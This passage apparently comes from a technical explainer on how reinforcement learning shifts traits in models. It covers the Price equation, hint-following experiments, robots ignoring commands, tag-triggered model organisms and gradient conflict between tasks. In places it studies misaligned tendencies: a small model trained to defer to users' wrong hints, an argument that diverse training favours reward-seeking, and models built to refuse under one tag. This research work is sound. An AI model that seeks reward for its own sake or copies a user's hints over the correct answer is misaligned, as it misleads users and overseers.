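This line is an instruction-specific constraint that works against a habit that training had strengthened. Comparing counts of creature words with and without the line would be a good way to test whether such an instruction still has its full effect, but OpenAI has published no such counts. The company kept the line in a released product, which suggests that it helped but doesn't show how much. The line covers only Codex, so a business that builds its own product on the same model would have to write its own.

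### An equation for traits that nobody rewarded

The goblins are an example of what Soubki and colleagues call trait hitchhiking, in which training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward doesn't explicitly target it. They compare it to a breeding experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. Belyaev selected silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

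The covariance formula for a change in a trait is part of a more general equation, which follows from the definition of an average. Let $P_t(x,y)$ be the probability of prompt $x$ together with output $y$ at training step $t$, and let $s_t(x,y)$ be the pair's trait score. The average trait level is

$$T_t = \sum_{x,y} P_t(x,y)\, s_t(x,y)$$

An update changes the probability of each pair by a factor $\omega = P_{t+1}/P_t$. The new probabilities must still sum to 1, so the average of $\omega$ under the old probabilities, written $E[\omega]$, is exactly 1. (This assumes that every output with some probability after the update already had some before it.) The trait level after the update is the sum of the new scores weighted by the new probabilities, which equals $E[\omega\, s_{t+1}]$. Writing the new score as the old one plus a change, $s_{t+1} = s_t + \Delta s$, and subtracting the old level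 gives

$$\Delta T = E[\omega s_t] - E[s_t] + E[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

Since $E[\omega] = 1$, the second term can be written as $E[\omega]\,E[s_t]$. The first two terms then match the definition of a covariance:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s_t) + E[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

This is the full Price equation. The covariance is called selection, and the added term, transmission, is the change that comes from the same outputs getting different scores.

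Suppose 10% of outputs mention a goblin, and an update multiplies the probability of each of them by 1.2. Their share rises to 12%, and the share of the other outputs falls from 90% to 88%, a factor of about 0.978. If an output scores 1 for mentioning a goblin and 0 otherwise, the covariance between score and factor is $0.10 \times 1.2 - 1 \times 0.10 = 0.02$, which equals the rise of 2 percentage points. The transmission term is zero, as it is for any property of the text itself. If the trait were instead some activity inside the model, and the update raised it by 0.01 on every text, transmission would add 0.01.

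Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a policy small enough to compute exactly, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common overall if it was more common among good answers, and less common if it was more common among bad ones.

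Unlike a language model, this small policy stores separate numbers for each prompt, so an update for one prompt leaves the numbers for all others unchanged. A trait can hitchhike on every training prompt, but it can't spread to a prompt outside the training set. Hitchhiking therefore doesn't require shared parameters, but the spread of goblins to conversations without the Nerdy prompt does.

### Training a model to follow bad hints

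The main experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. Soubki and colleagues gave it arithmetic questions with four options, such as $(36+22) \times 6$, along with a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The model scored 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, regardless of the hint. In different runs the hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and control runs had no hints. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question. The researchers ran every condition three times.

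The test of how far the model deferred to users used 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint named it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint named the other wrong one. It is 0 if the hint has no influence and 1 if the model always copies the hint. The instruction effect uses a similar subtraction.

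| Hint right during training | Score from always copying it | Influence of wrong hints after training |
|---|---|---|
| No hint given | – | Near zero |
| 10% | 10% | Near zero |
| 25% | 25% | Near zero |
| 50% | 50% | Model follows almost all of them |
| 75% | 75% | Model follows almost all of them |
| 90% | 90% | Model follows almost all of them |

The middle column helps explain the results. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying the hint scores higher than guessing only if the hint is right more often than that. A model that could do the arithmetic would have scored full marks without using the hint. This model was small and could write at most 16 tokens, which left it little room to work out an answer.

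The models also copied hints worded in ways that had not appeared in training, such as "A user has proposed B". The Price equation accounted well for the change. Its estimate, summed over all 100 updates, differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This is evidence about a mechanism, and it concerns a prompt gaining influence rather than an instruction losing it. It also fits the idea of a hitchhiker only loosely. In the small exact policy, the trait earned nothing and rose only because it accompanied good answers, whereas copying a hint that is right 75% of the time does earn rewards, even if the reward program never looks at the hint. A trait can help earn reward without the reward's designer noticing it. OpenAI's audit doesn't establish whether the goblins helped earn reward or only accompanied answers that did.

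### Why the equation can't forecast

Soubki and colleagues describe their method as accounting. They saved a copy of the model after every update, sampled answers from the older copy, and calculated how probable each answer was under the newer one. The ratio of the two probabilities is $\omega$, which can be computed only after the update. Forecasting would require further assumptions about how $\omega$ and the trait scores change during training.

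An experiment on a model's internal activity shows the difficulty. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, the word problems from the Echo Chamber experiment, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many patterns, to track 15 features. Before training, five of these features were the most associated with correct answers, five were the most associated with wrong answers, and five had no clear association with either. The researchers trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features, to keep the transmission term at zero.

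Over 20 updates, features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The Price estimate for each update closely matched the measured change (correlation 0.98). Feature activity levelled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. A developer could have guessed the direction of most changes from the initial associations alone, but not how large the changes would be.

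Rare traits are also hard to measure. In the hint experiment, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers per update for each version of the prompt. If a word appears in one answer out of 10,000, a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the estimated covariance will then be zero. Directly searching many more rollouts, as OpenAI did, is better suited to such words, but the developer has to know which words to search for.

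Predicting where a trait will spread is even harder. A developer could apply the equation separately to Nerdy prompts and ordinary prompts. Suppose the made-up rates are again 0.78% and 0.01%, and training on Nerdy prompts multiplies the probability of answers with goblins by 1.2 in both contexts. The covariance is then 0.156 percentage points for Nerdy prompts and 0.002 for ordinary ones. If training had left the probabilities of answers to ordinary prompts unchanged, $\omega$ would have been 1 for all of those answers and the covariance there would have been zero. The equation is correct in both cases, so it can't be used to predict which will occur. That depends on how much an update on one prompt changes the answers to another, which could be measured by a quantity like the $K_{ij}$ that Huang and colleagues used for outputs to the same question.

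Developers often want this kind of spread. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits, and found broad improvements on dozens of tests of aligned and beneficial behaviour, including in domains outside the training. A method that confined every update to its own context would have kept the goblin references in the Nerdy personality, but would also have prevented those improvements from spreading.

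Soubki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a remedy that acts on the reward. The developer subtracts a penalty for the unwanted trait:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, s_{\text{unwanted}}$$

If answers that mention goblins score 0.1 higher on average, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ cancels the advantage, and a larger penalty makes them score lower on average than answers that don't. A penalty applied to all prompts would also discourage goblins when a user asks for a fairy tale. To keep the word only where it belongs, a developer needs a penalty that depends on the prompt, like the reward that preserved both answer formats in the earlier calculation.

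### Whether varied training favours general habits

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with measurements that others can compare and test. They also want to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. They report that experiments across different training pipelines and models support the framework.

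*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, proposes that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when reinforcement learning tasks are more diverse. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn a high score, rather than behaving in ways that happen to earn one. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. For each tenfold cut in its starting probability, the diversity needed rises by a roughly constant factor.

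A simple calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget of 1,000 updates and divides it equally among $N$ environments, which are task settings with their own scoring. In each environment, the model starts by using a local trick 99% of the time and a general habit 1% of the time. Every update multiplies the weight of the local trick in that one environment by $e^{0.02}$. It multiplies the weight of the general habit by only $e^{0.01}$, but in all environments at once. After training, the ratio between them in each environment is

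$$\frac{p_{\text{general}}}{p_{\text{local}}} = \frac{1}{99}\, e^{10 - 20/N}$$

| Environments | Updates in each | Final share of the general habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 500 | 1% |
| 5 | 200 | 80% |
| 10 | 100 | 97% |

The local trick gains twice as much from each update, but with ten environments it gets only a tenth of the updates. This result assumes that the general habit's gains carry over between environments. If they stayed in the environment that produced them, the exponent would be $-10/N$, and the general habit would never rise above its initial 1%. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* said that the essay's argument, that diverse training favours general patterns, also holds only if updates transfer across environments. The spread of goblins from one ChatGPT personality to the others shows that some updates do transfer, at least for style.

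In a model trained on a broad mix of tasks, a habit that scores reasonably well on all of them, such as answering in numbered steps, could replace each task's own conventions. But following the prompt's instructions is also a general habit, and it does better wherever the score depends on those instructions.

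## When a model uses the instruction and when it can ignore it

The prompts in the training data partly determine whether a score depends on an instruction, as with the maths prompts that all ask for a boxed answer. Information theory provides a measure of an instruction's value in a given task mixture.

### What an instruction adds

Let $C$ be the instruction, $X$ the rest of the input and $A$ the action that earns the reward. The conditional mutual information between action and instruction is

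$$I(A; C \mid X) = H(A \mid X) - H(A \mid X, C)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The first term is the uncertainty about the right action after reading everything except the instruction, and the second is the uncertainty after reading the instruction too. The difference is how much the instruction reduces the uncertainty.

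The same quantity equals $H(C \mid X) - H(C \mid A, X)$, so it can't exceed $H(C \mid X)$, the uncertainty about the instruction given the rest of the input. If the rest of the input determines the instruction, the instruction adds no information.

Two topics and two rules combine into four prompts. In the first mixture below, every maths prompt requires a box and every chat prompt forbids one. The second mixture pairs each topic with both rules.

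| Prompt | Rewarded behaviour | Share, uncrossed | Share, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, "box the answer" | Box | 50% | 25% |
| Maths, "use no box" | No box | 0% | 25% |
| Chat, "box the answer" | Box | 0% | 25% |
| Chat, "use no box" | No box | 50% | 25% |

A model that uses only the topic, boxing maths answers but not chat answers, scores 100% on the uncrossed mixture and 50% on the crossed one. A model that follows the instruction scores 100% on both. The conditional mutual information between the instruction and the box, given the topic, is 0 bits in the uncrossed mixture, because the topic already determines whether the answer is boxed. Crossing raises it to 1 bit. The instruction seems to control the behaviour perfectly even in the uncrossed mixture, because the request for a box and the box itself always occur together.

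Partial crossing gives values in between. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts on each topic carry the opposite rule, reading the rule earns exactly $\varepsilon$ more reward than going by topic:

| Prompts with the opposite rule | Information in the instruction | Reward gained by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | 0 points |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 1 point |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 10 points |
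| 50% | 1 bit | 50 points |

Even a well-crossed mixture may fail to teach the rule if it is introduced late in training. If a model already boxes 99% of its maths answers even when the prompt forbids boxing, every rollout in most groups for such a prompt will score 0, and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

At 0 bits, a model that learned to read instructions in an earlier stage may keep reading them, but nothing in the training maintains the skill.

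### Robots that can see what to do

Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written command, such as "put the bowl on the stove", into movements. *LangForce*, one of the two works on robots that explain ignored commands in terms of information, applies the bound above with the image as $X$. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives an example of how images reveal commands. If a drawer is in view, the command is probably to open or close it.

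LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, happens to contain a natural experiment. It has four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial, Object and Long suites each scene goes with one task, but in the Goal suite all ten tasks share a scene, so only the command distinguishes them. *LangForce* trained one model with the commands and another on images alone. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took finished models and removed the commands only for testing. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

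| Model | Command | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenGR00T | Present | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| QwenGR00T | Absent in training and testing | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Present | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed for testing | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | Present | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Removed for testing | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
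| π0 | Present | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| π0 | Removed for testing | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

Three of the four models score about 10% on Goal without a command, as a robot would by picking one of the ten tasks at random. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same pattern after replacing every command with "do something". A version of π0 with an added steering method still completed 79.0%, 96.2% and 69.4% of the tasks in the first three suites, but only 5.4% in Goal.

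In contrast to the other results, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-Plus* that blanking the commands for OpenVLA-OFT caused a large drop in performance only in the Long suite. The other three works all report the collapse in Goal, as the information argument predicts.

The fourth model, π0, did badly in every suite without its commands, although it had learned the same tasks. It may depend more on the content of its commands, or a blank command may disrupt it just because the input is unfamiliar. Giving a robot a different command that it could carry out in the same scene helps to distinguish these explanations.

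### Commands that ask for something else

Fang and colleagues built such a test from LIBERO's scenes and recorded whether each robot completed the new task or the one it had learned there:

| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

When π0 was instructed to do a different task, it still completed the original one 45% of the time, far more often than when it had no instruction. Much of the earlier drop in its success rate therefore came from the blank instruction itself. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task only 0.4% of the time when instructed to, so the instruction can't have raised its completion rate for that task by more than 0.4 percentage points.

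The robots' inability to perform the new movements explains only some of these failures. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene and kept the new commands, average success rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had been drawing the robots away from tasks they could sometimes do.

Other tests gave similar results. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements. Fei and colleagues named a different object in the same scene, and the success rate fell almost to zero. In one case the command named butter, but the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

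In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested π0.5 by changing one part of the command at a time. The model completed 93.8% of the original tasks. Its success rate fell to 29.3% when the command named a different object, and to 0 in 260 attempts when it named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate.

Nearly all of these models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations. The exception is RIPT-VLA, one of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested, which starts as OpenVLA-OFT and is then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task. On reworded commands it succeeded 80.1% of the time, against 81.5% for OpenVLA-OFT. This small difference fits the information argument, because a reward for success doesn't make the command more useful in scenes that already reveal the task. But this is only one model, and a rewording test measures tolerance of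 paraphrase, so a robot that ignored commands would also pass.

These experiments measure a low instruction effect at one checkpoint, so they can't show that the effect fell. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) does describe a fall, in which extensive fine-tuning on one benchmark can improve a robot's scores while making it less sensitive to commands. The report calls this "VLA-to-VA degradation" because the language drops out of vision-language-action. Its remedy is to keep mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning, and it introduces RoboTwin-IF, which tests whether robots still follow commands.

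### Restoring the command's influence

Crossing is the most direct remedy. Hou and Zhao recorded demonstrations of several tasks in identical scenes and fine-tuned π0.5 on them:

| Training tasks | Tested on | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | That task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
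| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

Hou and Zhao regard the 90% as memorisation, since a robot with only one task doesn't need a command. They attribute the drop from 28% to 4% to dilution by the original tasks, most of which a robot can do without using the command. But both of those runs lasted 200,000 steps, so each new demonstration also appeared about a seventh as often in the run with the larger dataset. Either way, crossing makes the command useful to the model but doesn't guarantee that the model learns to use it.

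A second approach changes the training objective. *LangForce* trains one branch of a model on images alone and another on images and commands, and rewards the ratio between them:

$$\log \frac{\pi(A \mid X, C)}{p(A \mid X)} = \log p(C \mid A, X) - \log p(C \mid X)$$

The right-hand side is large when the command is easier to guess from the image and action together than from the image alone. The average of this ratio over the data is the conditional mutual information. The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark, and from 59.2% to 80.8% with a real arm that had learned to pick up four vegetables in one scene. *LangForce* still calls ambiguous scenes the more fundamental solution, and presents its objective as a way to use the large datasets that lack such scenes.

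Fang and colleagues leave the trained model alone and amplify the command's influence when the robot acts. They compute one movement with the command and one without it, then extrapolate:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

A value of $\omega$ above 1 amplifies the difference, so it has little effect if the command hardly changes the movement. When a separately trained image-only model supplied $a_{\text{without}}$, success on new commands rose from 13.2% to 21.7% for π0.5, but only from 0.4% to 2.1% for OpenVLA-OFT.

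The remedy closest to the argument is *CounterAlign* (Kondoh, Ota and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning. It pairs recorded movements with commands that don't match them and trains a classifier to recognise the mismatch. A second classifier distinguishes recorded movements from the model's own, and the reward combines the two scores. The same movement in the same scene can then receive a different reward depending on the command, without any new recordings. Two commands may begin with the same movement, so the method excludes commands that are too similar and treats doubtful pairs as unlabelled.

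On the modified tasks of *LIBERO-PRO*, their model succeeded 46% of the time in the Goal suite, compared with 17% for π0.5, and 63% of the time in the Spatial suite, compared with 55%. It did worse than π0.5 in some other tests. For example, when objects in the Object suite changed appearance, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 89% for π0.5.

### Two kinds of problem, two ways of reasoning

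Language models can also learn to maintain separate behaviours when the reward favours it. In the Echo Chamber experiment, one format came to dominate, but *Select and Improve*, by Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved two ways of reasoning and the model learned to use each on the problems it suited.

The problems are arithmetic on 11 numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of steps, and asks for the result. An inversion problem gives the steps and the result, and asks for the starting number. The model can reason forward, applying the steps in order, or backward, undoing them from the end. Either method can solve either kind of problem, but reasoning backward on an evaluation problem or forward on an inversion problem requires awkward algebra.

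The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture of the two. After this stage, the single-method copies had these success rates on problems of six to nine steps:

| Problem | Forward only | Backward only |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 97.1% | 11.9% |
| Inversion | 10.7% | 38.9% |

GRPO then rewarded correct answers. The forward-only copy ended at 58.3% overall and the backward-only copy at 50.8%. The mixed copy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. Within about 40 training steps, it learned to reason forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems, and then got better at both methods.

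The researchers also varied the share of evaluation problems in training. At 50%, 75% and 90%, the share of forward reasoning closely matched it. Someone who saw only the 90% run might have concluded that forward reasoning was taking over, but whether the model used it still depended on the problem.

This separation needed little extra reward, as the table shows. At 50-50, a model that always reasoned forward would succeed 53.9% of the time, and one that matched its method to the problem would succeed 68.0% of the time, a gap of 14 points. At 90-10, the gap shrinks to less than 3 points (88.5% and 91.3%), yet the model still separated the two. GRPO compares rollouts within a single prompt, so backward reasoning beats forward reasoning on an inversion problem however rare such problems are.

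No prompt in this experiment named a method. The model learned to choose its method from the type of problem, much as a model trained on the uncrossed mixture learns to choose its behaviour from the topic. The result shows that reinforcement learning can keep two behaviours in one model, but this training never rewarded the model for following a user's request to use backward reasoning on an evaluation problem.

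### Dependence on wording that shouldn't matter

A model can also come to depend too much on a feature that stays constant throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac et al., 2024) calls one version of this prompt overfitting, by analogy with earlier work on reinforcement learning agents that rely on irrelevant details of what they observe. A model overfits to its prompt if it earns significantly more reward with the prompt format used in training than with another format that contains the same information.

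Researchers used PPO to train language models to act in two text-based environments, one about finding objects in a grid and the other about household tasks. They presented the same goal, observations and possible actions in four formats: each item on its own line, the items in a different order, XML-style tags, and ordinary prose. After training on the first format alone, two Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of household tasks in that format, up from at most 45% before training, but did markedly worse in the others.

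The format never varied during training, so it carried no information and the model lost no reward by depending on it. Aissi and colleagues add a term to the training loss that makes the model's internal representations of the same situation more similar across formats. This improved performance on formats not used in the PPO training. Applying such a term to an instruction-specific constraint would be a mistake, because a model has to represent "use lists" and "use no lists" differently to obey each one.

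In later work, Choi studied when supervised fine-tuning makes language models less sensitive to paraphrase, and Fei and colleagues reworded the commands given to robots. The most extreme result involves an irrelevant tag.

### One tag's gain is the other's loss

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before the same multiple-choice science questions. A version of the work appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*.

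The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses under tag B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, the model chose each name about half the time under either tag.

The model then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on 480 prompts, all with tag A. It came to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy under tag A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and accuracy under tag B fell from 40% to zero. Training on tag B instead had the reverse effect.

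This is selection again, with characters in place of answer formats. Suppose the model picks character $i$ with probability $w_i$, set by a logit $\eta_i$, and that the characters themselves don't change. If $r_i$ is the average reward that character $i$ earns in training, the model's average reward is $J = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and gradient ascent changes the logits at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - J)$$

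This equation does not include the tag, so a change learned under tag A also applies under tag B. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that, if some characters earn less than the top reward $r^*$, a lead between two characters that both earn $r^*$ grows. The gap between their logits changes at the rate $(w_i - w_j)(r^* - J)$, which is positive whenever $w_i > w_j$.

The tag's instruction effect, the difference in accuracy between the two tags, rose from zero to 63 points, even though tag A was on every training prompt and so carried no information during training. Supervised fine-tuning had already made each character depend on the tag, and reinforcement learning only selected between the characters. A constant cue can therefore lose, keep or gain influence, depending on what the model learned before reinforcement learning.

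Accuracy under the untrained tag also fell to zero in every run with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The same happened when two different question sets replaced the tags. The separation was less complete when the characters reasoned in different languages. After training under tag B, where only the Chinese reasoner answered, the model always reasoned in Chinese under that tag but sometimes went back to English under tag A. The researchers built these models to fail in this way, so the experiment is evidence of a possible mechanism but little evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

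### What decides between separation and merger

A larger version of the experiment helps show where it differs from *Select and Improve*. It had six tags and 20 characters, and each character answered under three tags and refused under the other three. Barzdukas and colleagues trained the model on tags A, D and F. Under any one of these tags, ten characters would have earned the reward equally well. The model settled on the only character that answers under all three, and accuracy under B, C and E fell to zero. If the model had chosen a character separately for each tag, nothing would have favoured this character over the other nine that answer under that tag.

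Both experiments began with a model that had several behaviours. In *Select and Improve*, no single method was good at both kinds of problem, so a model that distinguished them earned more reward. In the 20-character experiment, one character was good enough for everything in training, so the model earned no extra reward by choosing a character according to the tag. Behaviours tend to stay separate when training includes contexts that reward different ones, the model can tell those contexts apart, and it still produces each behaviour often enough to be rewarded for it. Otherwise, one behaviour can replace the others without lowering the training score. Training the original Alice and Bob model on both tags at once would test this directly, because the model could then earn the full reward only by matching the name to the tag.

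For a constraint to be instruction-specific, the instruction itself must distinguish the contexts. A developer can check this by training a copy of the model without the instructions, as *LangForce* did with robots. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of 24 household tasks, the copy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the copy trained with them 47.8%, so the instructions added about 3 percentage points.

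Two models can have similar training losses but perform very differently in new scenes. On two collections of real robot recordings, the copy without commands had a training loss of 0.13, close to the full model's 0.08. But it completed almost none of the tasks in simulated scenes it had not seen before.

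## Chat and mathematics in one training run: conflicting and unequal updates

Training on a mixture of tasks can reward a different behaviour in each context and still produce a model that neglects one of those behaviours. One cause is interference between tasks such as maths and chat. Researchers have measured this mostly through test scores and parameter changes, so their results are evidence about how interference works. A few experiments also measured whether models followed instructions, but none compared prompts with and without the instruction.

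### When one task's step undoes another's

The gradient of a task's average reward is a list with one number per parameter. It gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that reward fastest. Let $g_m$ be the gradient for maths and $g_c$ the gradient for chat. A small step of size $\eta$ along the maths gradient changes the chat reward by about

$$\Delta J_c \approx \eta\,\langle g_m, g_c\rangle$$

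The inner product $\langle g_m, g_c\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is negative, a step for maths harms chat. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use the same approximation to decide which domain a model should train on next. Dividing the inner product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for the same direction.

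Take a model with two parameters, where $g_m = (4, 0)$ and $g_c = (-1, 1)$. The inner product is $4 \times (-1) + 0 \times 1 = -4$. With a step size of 0.01, the rewards change as follows:

| Update | Direction | Change in maths reward | Change in chat reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths only | (4, 0) | +0.16 | −0.04 |
| Chat only | (−1, 1) | −0.04 | +0.02 |
| Sum of both | (3, 1) | +0.12 | −0.02 |
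| Sum after PCGrad | (2, 3) | +0.08 | +0.01 |

Training on both tasks with the plain sum makes the model worse at chat. PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is a remedy that Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, developed for image recognition and simulated robots. When the inner product is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

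$$g_m' = g_m - \frac{\langle g_m, g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\, g_c$$

Here $g_m' = (4,0) + 2\,(-1,1) = (2,2)$. The same formula with the roles swapped gives $g_c' = (-1,1) + \tfrac14\,(4,0) = (0,1)$. Their sum is (2, 3), and both rewards now rise.

The total gain falls from 0.10 to 0.09 because, for small steps, following the plain sum raises the combined reward fastest. Yu and colleagues accordingly expect conflict to cause trouble in combination with very unequal gradients and high curvature, rather than by itself. High curvature means that the gradients change quickly as the parameters move. Under these conditions, a step raises the dominant task's reward by less than its gradient indicates and lowers the other task's reward by more.

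The example shows why unequal lengths matter. Under the plain sum, the chat reward falls only if

$$\cos\phi < -\frac{\lVert g_c\rVert}{\lVert g_m\rVert}$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. The maths gradient is 2.8 times as long as the chat gradient, so any cosine below −0.35 does harm, and the actual cosine is −0.71. If the gradients had equal lengths, the threshold would be −1 and no conflict could make either task worse.

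*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its long-run behaviour hard to analyse. PCGrad also stalls when two gradients are exactly opposed, because the projection reduces both to zero. Suppose a model could adjust only its tendency to use lists, on all prompts alike, and maths rewards favoured more lists while chat rewards favoured fewer. PCGrad would leave the tendency unchanged.

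### Surgery on each part of the network

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their main runs mixed maths and chat prompts in equal parts. A maths answer scored 1 if it matched the reference, and a separate reward model scored the chat replies. At intervals during training, the researchers computed separate gradients for the maths and chat samples. The two gradients often conflicted, and they differed in magnitude.

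The degree of conflict varied between parts of the network. These models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that links MLP layers to stored knowledge and attention layers to routing information and reasoning. Two tasks could therefore conflict in one type of layer and be compatible in the other, though the experiments don't establish that this difference in function causes the pattern.

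Applying PCGrad's projection to the whole model at once can miss a conflict within one module. Suppose the example had a second module in which both gradients are (1, 2). Their inner product there is +5, which brings the total to +1, so PCGrad changes nothing, even though the first module's inner product is still −4. If the second module's inner product were +1 instead, the total would be −3, and PCGrad would alter the gradients in both modules, even though they agree in the second. Modular Gradient Surgery runs the test and the projection separately in each module. These steps took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour training run.

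The table compares it with the alternatives. One of the three chat tests is scored from −100 to 100, so the chat average can be negative. The overall score also includes tests of general knowledge and logic.

| Model | Training | Maths | Chat | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Maths, then chat | 32.1 | 31.0 | 21.4 | 27.9 |
| Llama | Chat, then maths | 36.0 | −0.1 | 21.3 | 21.5 |
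| Llama | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 25.9 |
| Llama | Whole-model PCGrad | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama | Modular surgery | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | Maths, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 24.8 | 39.7 |
| Qwen | Chat, then maths | 60.4 | 41.0 | 24.4 | 42.0 |
| Qwen | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 | 40.4 |
| Qwen | Whole-model PCGrad | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen | Modular surgery | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 44.9 |

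Modular surgery beat plain mixing by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Most of that gain comes from PCGrad itself, since applying it to the whole model scored only 0.1 and 0.7 points lower. The gain on Qwen also came largely from one chat test, AlpacaEval, in which another model judges answers against a reference. Qwen's score on it rose from 26.2 to 59.3, while the other two chat tests gained 1.2 and 3.5 points, for an average chat gain of 12.6 points.

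The instruction-following column, which is the most relevant here, averages two tests in which a program checks constraints such as "do not use commas". These runs included no training on such constraints. Qwen scored 6 points higher with modular surgery than with plain mixing, which suggests that interference between maths and chat can also affect compliance with constraints. However, the column only gives compliance rates for finished models, so it doesn't compare the effect of an instruction at two checkpoints.

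For Qwen, at least, adding instruction-following prompts with a direct reward for obeying constraints had a larger effect than removing conflict between the other tasks. With plain mixing, Qwen scored 33.2 on the instruction tests after training on all three tasks, 11 points more than after training on two. Once those prompts were included, modular surgery added only another half point, and its overall lead over plain mixing shrank to 0.4 points. On Llama, the overall lead was still 5.3 points.

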